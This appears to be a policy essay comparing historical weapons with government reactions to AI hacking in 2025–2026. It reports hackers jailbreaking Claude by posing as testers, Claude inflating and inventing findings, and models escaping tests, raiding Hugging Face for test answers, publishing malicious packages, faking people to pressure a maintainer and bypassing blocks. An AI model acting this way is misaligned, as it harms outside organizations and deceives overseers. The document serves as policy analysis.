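A defense that seemed sufficient discouraged the Germans from building tanks but did not stop the British from using gas. The most likely reason is that British leaders wanted to attack and needed a way to get their troops through the German trenches, which masks could not provide. After a failed AI operation, better security might satisfy officials who only wanted to protect their own data centers, but it would not satisfy those who wanted to disable a rival's.

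Both sides also had to decide what had gone wrong. Hartley's list of German mistakes at Ypres showed how to do better, and Haig expected a better-prepared gas attack to be decisive. The German Sixth Army attributed most of what the tanks had achieved to surprise, which the British could not repeat so easily. An intelligence service that attributed a near miss with AI to an unknown software flaw would probably recommend fixing the flaw. If it thought the system had nearly won despite a clumsy operator, it would be more likely to recommend building a similar system.

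These are only two cases, and they differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Both also happened during a war, when Britain and Germany already had strong reasons to hurt each other. A government at peace would have more time to study the failure and more to lose by retaliating. But it would face the same risk as the Germans if it relied on a defense designed for the first version of a weapon. The Germans had prepared for the few dozen slow tanks they saw in 1916, and fourteen months later they faced nearly four hundred.

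## Stuxnet: a covert software operation that was exposed

Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a closer parallel to a failed AI operation than gas or tanks, because it was secret software. The United States and Israel made it only to slow Iran's nuclear program, and did not expect it to defeat every rival. After it became public in 2010, other governments could decide whether they wanted similar weapons.

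### What Stuxnet did to Natanz

The American government feared that Iran would use its enrichment plant at Natanz to make material for a bomb. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that President George W. Bush disliked both of his options, which were to support an Israeli air strike or to keep negotiating and risk Israel striking anyway. He asked for a third, and the military's Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation, which became known as Olympic Games.

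After years of planning and simulation, the attackers got Stuxnet into the computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them shook apart. The operators saw recordings of normal readings from weeks earlier, so the managers blamed the failures on human error.

The number of centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed is uncertain. International inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, a record for the Natanz plant, but by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggested Stuxnet as a possible cause. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers. By February 2011 the three analysts were more confident, and Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but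 atom work goes on* (2011) reports their view that the effect was "significant". The figure of 1,000 is still an inference from the number of machines Iran replaced, and may include some that wore out.

The length of the delay depends on what one measures. Albright and his colleagues concluded that Stuxnet set back the centrifuge program at Natanz in 2010 and helped slow the plant's expansion. But in a passage that Iran Times quotes, they added that it did not "even delay" the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. They thought destroying centrifuges this way might be harder than people assumed.

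They also gave a reason to take the loss seriously. Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had installed 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 in routine operation, which would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing another 1,000 to Stuxnet would have used up a fifth to a half of that reserve.

Some writers think Stuxnet may have helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. This is hard to test, since the United States was also tightening economic sanctions. Stuxnet did not settle the dispute, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked targets in Iran, including Natanz.

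### How it became public

*Stuxnet* (Shakarian, 2011) reports that on 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, identified malicious software that spread through USB memory sticks. One of its researchers described the software on an internet security forum on 12 July. Over the following months, specialists at several companies established that the program targeted industrial equipment and that most of the infected computers were in Iran. The attackers had kept the operation secret while the centrifuges were breaking, but it was exposed when the program spread further than they intended.

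Establishing who was responsible took longer. In late 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. In January 2011 The New York Times reported that Israel had tested the program. In 2012 its reporter David Sanger described the joint American and Israeli operation, partly from interviews with American officials who had taken part. Much of the official record is still classified, so the public attribution comes mainly from journalism.

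That public attribution took about two years, but Iran acted on its suspicions before then. If a failed AI operation became known, the victims might also act long before anyone proved who was responsible or how much of the work the AI had done.

### Iran's cyber build-up

Iran responded mainly by building up its own cyber forces rather than by retaliating militarily. Between 2010 and 2012 it created new military and civilian agencies and began work on a national intranet that foreigners would find harder to attack, according to Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*. Officials may have planned one of the new bodies, the Cyber Defense Command, before they knew about Stuxnet. Blessing (2020), in *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, dates the command to 2010, though Craig dates Iran's military cyber units to about 2011. Iran also already had some hackers. In 2009 a group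 called the Iranian Cyber Army redirected visitors from Twitter to a page of anti-American propaganda.

Iran's attacks became much more frequent. In a database of cyber incidents between rival states, Craig found no more than one Iranian operation under way in any year before 2011, but 17 in 2015 and 10 in 2016. Of the 33 incidents that Iran started between 2000 and 2016, 13 were against the United States, a much stronger power, so the risk of American retaliation evidently did not deter Iran.

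Craig calls Stuxnet the likely "proximate cause" of the build-up, since Iran's rivalries with the United States and Israel were much older. But because Stuxnet and the new cyber units came within a year or two of each other, Craig cannot tell how much of the increase in Iran's attacks was due to a desire for revenge and how much to improved skill.

The two best-known Iranian operations began in 2012. In August, a program called Shamoon destroyed data on more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. At about the same time, Iranian hackers began flooding the websites of American banks with traffic, which disrupted online banking. Later, the casino owner Sheldon Adelson said the United States should bomb Iran's nuclear plants instead of negotiating. Within months, Iranian hackers attacked his company and caused large financial losses.

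The US National Security Agency (NSA) assessed the first two operations in a secret April 2013 memo, *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* (the NSA's British counterpart). Intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. Craig instead attributes them to tighter sanctions. The NSA had better sources, but "Western activities" could include sanctions as well as Stuxnet.

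In the memo, the NSA also noted that Iran's own oil industry had been attacked in April 2012, four months before Shamoon, and judged that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". The Intercept (2015), which published the memo, took this as a sign that American intelligence feared Western attacks had taught Iran to make better ones. That is a fair reading, but the memo does not say that Iran had learned from Stuxnet. It describes a lesson from the April attack, which the NSA considered similar to Shamoon.

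None of the Iranian attacks of 2012 and 2013 broke machinery as Stuxnet had. They erased files and flooded websites, which is much simpler. Blessing warns that once a state uses a cyberweapon, others can quickly modify it and use it themselves, and many people feared this when Stuxnet's code became public. But its destructive part worked only on the control system at Natanz, and earlier malicious programs had already revealed most of its methods of getting into computers. Iran copied the general idea of sabotaging an enemy with software and carried it out with cheaper tools. The Soviet Union, by contrast, copied the American design for the atomic bomb as closely as it could.

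### What other states did

Many more states created military cyber forces after 2010, but the increase had begun before Stuxnet became public. Blessing counted the cyber forces of all United Nations members with armed forces and recorded where each stood in the military hierarchy.

| Year | States with a cyber force | Within existing units | New specialized command | Independent command, branch or service |
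|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 25 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| 2015 | 48 | 26 | 15 | 7 |
| 2018 | 61 | 23 | 21 | 17 |

The number of states with cyber forces rose mainly after 2007, when it stood at ten. An average of five states a year created one between then and 2010. The pace then fell slightly, to 4.6 a year until 2015 and 4.3 a year until 2018. If Stuxnet had persuaded many governments that saw no use for a cyber force to create one, the pace should have risen after 2010. The attacks that disrupted Estonia's banks and government in 2007 fit the timing better.

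American programs are the clearest case of investment that began before Stuxnet was exposed. The United States had joint military units for cyber operations from 2001, and a unit called Network Warfare ran from 2005 until 2010, when US Cyber Command began work. The Americans had also helped to make Stuxnet, so they knew what such a program could do before a Belarusian company reported it. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) dates cyber attacks by armed forces to the 1990s.

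The clearest change after 2010 was in the status of these forces. In 2005 every cyber force belonged to an existing part of the military, such as an intelligence agency or a signals unit. Of the 61 states, 38 had a specialized or independent force by 2018. Some of this would have happened anyway, because successful units tend to grow and seek higher status.

Governments also became more open about their offensive cyber programs. By 2018 the United States, France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Estonia had disclosed that their armed forces were developing offensive cyber capabilities, according to *Preparing for Cyber Conflict* (Pernik 2018). Cybersecurity programs spread too, though most had no declared military purpose. Of the UN's 193 members, 68 had such programs in 2011 and 114 in 2012, according to UN assessments cited in *National Perceptions of Cyber Threats* (Lewis 2014). Better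 counting probably explains part of that increase.

Exposure may have led governments to spend more on forces they already had, which these figures would not show because they count organizations. Aanonsen writes that alarm after Stuxnet led to a surge in defense budgets and investment in cyber capabilities, and Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* describes a report that reached a similar conclusion. Neither source compares spending before and after Stuxnet, so the claim is plausible but unproven outside Iran.

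### Did exposure spread cyber operations?

Those who think Stuxnet changed international politics argue that it made cyber attacks frightening and respectable. Shakarian called it a revolution in military affairs. Leon Panetta, who was director of the CIA and then secretary of defense, warned that the United States could expect a cyber attack as serious as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Aanonsen argues that officials and scholars also came to see such operations as a useful option between diplomacy and war. In June 2019, for example, the United States attacked Iranian intelligence and missile-control computers on the day President Trump rejected a conventional strike. A government that treats software sabotage as the moderate choice has less standing to condemn other governments for using it.

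However, some of the alarm predated Stuxnet. Dunn Cavelty (2017) finds that the official picture of the cyber threat had been fairly stable since the late 1990s, and that Stuxnet did not change it substantially. As with Sputnik and American education, the event may have mainly given a new argument to people who already wanted more money for cyber forces.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay drew a different lesson in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He found that Stuxnet supported the opposite of three beliefs held by many experts: that the internet favored weak states over strong ones, made attack easier than defense, and undermined deterrence by hiding the attacker. Two states with excellent intelligence services attacked a weaker one, found it difficult, and gained only a little. They chose software because they were reluctant to start an open war, which suggests that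 deterrence was working.

Lindsay defended this view the following year in an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, a scholar who believed in a cyber revolution (Lindsay and Kello, in *A Cyber Disagreement*). The Bush administration had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That sum excluded what the American and Israeli agencies had already spent on staff, equipment and experience. Yet Iran's defenses were poor, because it used default passwords and had not fixed publicly known flaws.

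The need for secrecy also limited the damage. Stuxnet's makers designed it to make enrichment less efficient, because a sudden catastrophe might have given it away. Once it became public, security experts around the world gave Iran free analysis and repairs. Lindsay added that a surprise cyber attack does little to change the balance of power unless the attacker quickly follows it with conventional force.

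Kello replied that the harm was growing with each attack, from Estonia to Natanz to Saudi Aramco, and that nobody knew where it would stop. He argued that the absence of catastrophic cyberattacks proved little, since fear of retaliation might explain it, as it explains the absence of nuclear attacks. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison is weak because everyone knows what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

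Later events mostly support Lindsay. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine for several hours in 2015 and again in 2016, and disrupted satellite communications when Russia invaded in 2022, but no cyber attack has decided a war. By early 2022, Iran and its two opponents had carried out more than fifty known operations against each other, and neither side had forced the other to give in.

Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, offers the explanation that an attacker who wants more speed, damage or control usually has to give up some of the other two. Jason Healey replies that states may not have been willing to take greater risks. Even if Maschmeyer is right about human hackers, the trade-off might not apply to a very capable AI system, which could prepare many careful attacks at once. Stuxnet can't show whether such a system would do much better.

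### Investment in a weapon that was not decisive

Lindsay was probably right that Stuxnet achieved little, but states invested in cyber forces anyway. Even forces that could not win a war were useful for espionage, harassment and reprisals that were unlikely to start one. Iran could never defeat the United States, but being able to hurt American banks was still worth having.

Stalin, too, raced for a weapon that his military planners did not consider decisive. But investment in AI weapons after a failed operation might look quite different from his crash program. Dozens of governments might each set up a modest AI command for sabotage and spying, without expecting to dominate anyone. Iran was able to enter cyber conflict cheaply because flooding websites and erasing files did not require a weapon as advanced as Stuxnet. If useful AI attacks required a system as strong as the one that had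 failed, far fewer governments could follow, and they would have to spend much more.

The exposure of Stuxnet also gave officials unusually good evidence of its limits, because researchers took apart copies of the program and found that it was tailored to one plant. After a failed AI operation, investigators might recover only the tools the system had used, while the system itself remained on its owner's computers. They would then know what it had done on one occasion, but not what else it could do.

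## How governments reacted to AI hacking and to Claude Mythos

Human programmers spent years preparing Stuxnet. In 2025 and 2026 governments learned that AI systems could do much of this kind of work themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, caught hackers using one of its products for espionage. In April 2026 it announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Of these three events, the espionage had the least effect on policy, although it was the only attack.

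### The espionage campaign of 2025

The hackers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into the computers of about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could confirm only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, and alerted the victims and the authorities. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November.

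The campaign was new because Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at a pace no human team could match, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. The hackers got around the model's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless. Most of their other software was ordinary tools that anyone can download.

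Claude also often exaggerated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Some of the login details it claimed to have stolen did not work, and some of its supposedly important discoveries turned out to be public information. The hackers had to spend time checking everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports that some outside researchers doubted the campaign had been very effective. The article treats the campaign as a major escalation because of its speed, and notes that Anthropic could detect the hackers only because they used a model it controlled. Hackers who run a freely available model on their own machines leave its developer no record of their activity. Whether outsiders learned of the operation and attributed it to AI therefore depended on one company's records and its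 willingness to publish what was in them.

The response in Washington was muted. Members of Congress discussed the campaign at a hearing on 17 December. But in the weeks after Anthropic's report, the administration approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Trump signed an order meant to override state AI laws. A Lawfare podcast discussed the two decisions together. Just Security warned that the chips would help China produce more unsafe models, and faster.

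Officials had some reason to be unimpressed, since Chinese groups were already breaking into American telecommunications networks and a competent human team might also have got into a few of 30 targets. Some of them also distrusted Anthropic. In October 2025, a month before the company published its alarming news about AI, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, had accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as the law firm Jones Walker recalls.

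### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was a general-purpose model, and some of its hacking skill came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that it could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software by itself. One flaw, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Mythos had also escaped from a restricted test environment, one of several such incidents that year.

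Anthropic gave a limited version of Claude Mythos to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic offered $100 million worth of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less) that they gave the model and $125 per million that it produced.

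For a short time, one company and its chosen partners had a capability that every government might want. This looks a little like the American nuclear monopoly after Hiroshima, but that lasted four years. By 5 May, four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos and Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Unlike an atomic bomb, Mythos could also help with repairs, because defenders as well as attackers can use it to find flaws.

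### Reactions in China

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates the views of Chinese technology writers and analysts in the days after the announcement. Few of them loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. This is surprising because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls against China, and people in China sometimes call Claude "anti-China AI". A writer at the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to describe Mythos without releasing it, arguing that publicity would make defenders act and a release might cause a disaster.

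An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that if everything Anthropic had written was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. The researcher was exaggerating, and added that the published flaws would not let anyone empty a payment account. But the researcher also said that a model like Mythos would let people with almost no skill attempt attacks that had once taken experts months.

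Other writers suspected a commercial motive. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, compared Glasswing to a protection racket, saying Anthropic could warn that evil nations would soon have the same capability and then sell protection to whoever paid enough and shared its values. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, attributed the limited release to both real concern about safety and a wish to control prices.

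Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried most about Chinese companies being excluded from Glasswing. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's members would hear of those flaws early and repair them, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. Founder Park worried that if American companies stopped selling their best models to the public, weaker Chinese laboratories could no longer train on those models' answers, or even find out how the models solved problems.

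These writers feared falling further behind and depending on a rival's goodwill, which is close to what drove Stalin after Hiroshima. None of them expected Mythos to let the United States dominate China. Brodie thought that displays of capability usually avoid political trouble, but Glasswing still looked threatening to people it left undefended, even though it was purely defensive and meant to be reassuring.

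But these were journalists, engineers and consultants, and the Chinese government may have seen things differently. Stalin took Hiroshima seriously even while Soviet newspapers played it down.

### What Washington did

The Trump administration had spent its first fifteen months removing rules on AI. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that asked developers to test their models for safety and share the results. After Mythos, his officials repeatedly intervened in how companies tested and released their models.

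| Date in 2026 | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing |
| 5 May | Announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 21 May | Called off the signing of an order on vetting advanced models |
| 2 June | Issued the order with a shorter review period |
| 5 June | Issued a memorandum on AI in national security |
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models |
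| 30 June | Lifted that ban |
| 4 August | Agreed on a voluntary review framework with leading AI companies |

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the testing agreements of 5 May a sharp change of approach. But the order on vetting nearly failed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, who had already left his post, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump told reporters that he did not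 want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own defenses. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate the search for software flaws. The NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", based partly on a classified test of their hacking ability.

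Developers of these models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The order explicitly rules out using this section to create compulsory licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the order's voluntary nature a "fiction".

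Thierer's suspicion soon looked reasonable. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model sold to the public. The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market posed the same risk, but it complied by disabling both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

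The department lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart (2026) calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. So in practice the government took more control than its order had given it. The August framework was voluntary again, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the details private.

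The ban also cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The ban gave US allies a reason to develop their own AI, even if they did not fear an American attack. This concern about losing access resembles that of the IDC analysts in China, and Washington caused it while trying to stop foreigners from obtaining a dangerous capability.

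In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI-powered cyberattacks in a joint statement. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes its forecast: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The statement named no company and urged leaders to use AI in their own defense.

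### Did Mythos cause the order?

Many observers thought Mythos had made the US government take AI more seriously. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos. An acquaintance from the national security world told Rinehart, who had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

The order seems to have been a response to Mythos. Officials were briefing companies on a possible order within about three weeks of the Mythos announcement. The order is mostly about hacking, which Mythos did unusually well, and doesn't cover AI and biological weapons, for example. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury's prominent role may reflect the influence that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gained over AI policy after Mythos.

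But other pressures also contributed to the change. The Week's *AI* lists Mythos as the first of three causes. The administration's July 2025 AI plan had already called for more evaluation of national security risks in advanced models. Days before the canceled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right demanded mandatory testing. Because GPT-5.5 could soon do much the same things as Mythos, officials would have faced the problem within weeks even if Anthropic had said nothing.

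They might have taken it less seriously, though. A company loses money by refusing to sell its best product, so the refusal is better evidence of danger than a warning alone. Founder Park's point about protection money weakens this argument, since Anthropic was still charging a few large customers high prices.

Mythos probably explains when the order came and why it dealt with hacking. The fear of falling behind China better explains why the order was voluntary. In May 2026, the president postponed even a mild form of state control because he wanted to stay ahead in a race. By contrast, in the argument about a failed attempt, racing naturally leads governments to take control of their AI companies.

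### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps data on the internet private and proves who sent it. The companies say the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, but are no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They also say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

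The companies told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, and they are keeping their techniques and the exact dates of discovery secret. Even without the data, their statement creates what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because every government now knows that such weaknesses exist and that researchers working with advanced AI found them. Governments can also infer that the weaknesses are in the older methods, because the companies recommend the newer ones. The companies would answer that secrecy could not have lasted, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

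Official reactions had begun three days earlier, on 2 December, when the NSA advised operators of America's most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" the change to post-quantum cryptography. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the advice the same day. The change was already policy, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the government had a deadline on 1 January.

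The public message was confusing. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the NSA urged haste, but it also joined two other government offices in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell to its lowest price in two years. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the administration to calm people. An American official told them that "people don't need to hoard food". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

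Britain supported the American assessment. The prime minister's office agreed that the advances could seriously threaten encryption, but not imminently, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid. He would not say which methods were affected, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. On the same day, the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advised organizations to prepare for faster change.

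Chinese state television's finance channel reported the companies' statement without comment. 新快报's *两大AI巨头联合声明* (2026) ("Joint statement by two AI giants") reproduced the item on 6 December. Chinese media were more interested in what Chinese models could do. China is holding a competition to choose its own new encryption standards, and in September it published 119 proposals for researchers anywhere to attack. A team from universities in Finland and China collected 556 security findings in the first two months. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped with 63 of these findings, 56 of which involved a single model from the company Z.ai.

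*中国大模型揪出数十个新加密标准漏洞 AI展现高效审查能力* ("Chinese models uncover dozens of flaws in new encryption standards"), a 2026 article on the portal China.com (中华网), presented these results as evidence of Chinese AI's importance in cryptography worldwide, but made clear that the flaws were in experimental proposals, not in systems that protect bank transfers. Finding flaws in new proposals is much easier than finding them in methods that experts have attacked for decades. Chinese models are evidently useful for this kind of research, but the results don't show that they can match the American discoveries.

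### Why the announcements had more effect

The espionage campaign contained little that officials did not already expect of Chinese hackers. Suppose that an official gives a 20 percent chance to the hypothesis that AI can outdo the best human hackers. A few successful break-ins among 30 targets might have a likelihood of 50 percent if the hypothesis is true and 40 percent if it is false, because capable people manage this regularly. The official's belief then rises only to about 24 percent. Serious flaws that experts had overlooked for years are much harder to explain without a very capable AI. If their discovery has a likelihood of 50 percent against 5 percent, the belief rises to about 71 percent. (These numbers are invented too.)

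Others could also check the later claims. Glasswing's members had to repair the flaws in their own software, so they would have noticed if the flaws weren't real. OpenAI also soon had a model with similar skills. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, and the British agency vouched for the discovery. Almost all the evidence about the earlier espionage campaign, however, was in Anthropic's own records, and some experts complained that the company had published too few details for others to use.

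Governments could also act on the announcements, whereas Anthropic had already banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign by the time the public heard of it. The Mythos announcement implied that every government had undiscovered flaws in its systems and perhaps a few months to repair them before hostile states had similar models. The cryptographic weaknesses were also urgent, despite the reassurances, because the NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The US government also has much more influence over an American company than over hackers in China.

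The comparison is imperfect. Models improved considerably in the five months between the report on the campaign and the announcement of Mythos. The campaign may also have made Mythos more frightening, because officials now had an example of what hackers would do with such a model. If the hackers had shut down a power grid, the US government would very likely have acted before Mythos was announced.

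If an attempt at decisive action broke down early, governments might still respond as weakly as they did in November 2025, especially if one company held most of the evidence. A near miss would look different from ordinary hacking, and governments would judge it knowing about Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses. So far, they have publicly used that knowledge mainly to repair their own systems, test models and control who gets them, and no government has announced a crash program to build a decisive weapon. But American officials had time to plan a response to the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies reported them privately before announcing them. After a near miss, officials would have to act at once, and Frazier and Rozenshtein expect that a White House without settled procedures would overreach.

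## How governments reacted when AI agents broke out of tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) attacked organizations that nobody had meant them to attack, during tests run by their developers or by a government institute. In the 2025 misuse of Claude Code, by contrast, hackers chose the targets. The 2026 incidents are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether a failed attempt would set off a race between states. The agents broke into other people's computers, the public found out, and the companies confirmed that their models were responsible. Several governments opened inquiries, two American legislators proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the United States and China agreed to talk. Neither country is known to have started a new program to build decisive AI.

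### What the agents did

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had run on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, and they targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the answers to the test. They took answers from its main database. They also reached some internal data sets and credentials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI later found that they had used four accounts on other services. OpenAI shut down the prototype.

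The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into three organizations, beginning in April. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from one company and reached several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used it to steal credentials from a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's web application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

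On 4 August the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident in its own tests. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real harm and noted that the agents had not escaped, because it had given them internet access, but it had not expected behavior this severe.

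On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent, which had been researching public spending on medicines, opened both public and non-public files. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports no evidence that it reached personal information. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, three months before the announcement.

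Three days after Albanese spoke, Moon reported in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had also targeted sites of the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

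Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, had meanwhile reconstructed months of such activity from the logs of a public web-scanning service. It attributed roughly 30,000 scans to agents, according to *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), an article on the activist website YAC News. Many of the agents were looking for ordinary public information. One was looking for the cost of skin medicines in a few Australian districts. When a government health agency blocked its download, the agent kept trying until it got the file from another server. Other agents tested websites for weaknesses when a simple request failed, apparently without success.

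### Careless testers or disobedient models

Governments should draw different conclusions from these incidents depending on whether they blame the models or the people testing them. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed experts on both sides for *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He thought the problem must be hard to solve, because several developers had it even though each stood to lose billions by failing to solve it.

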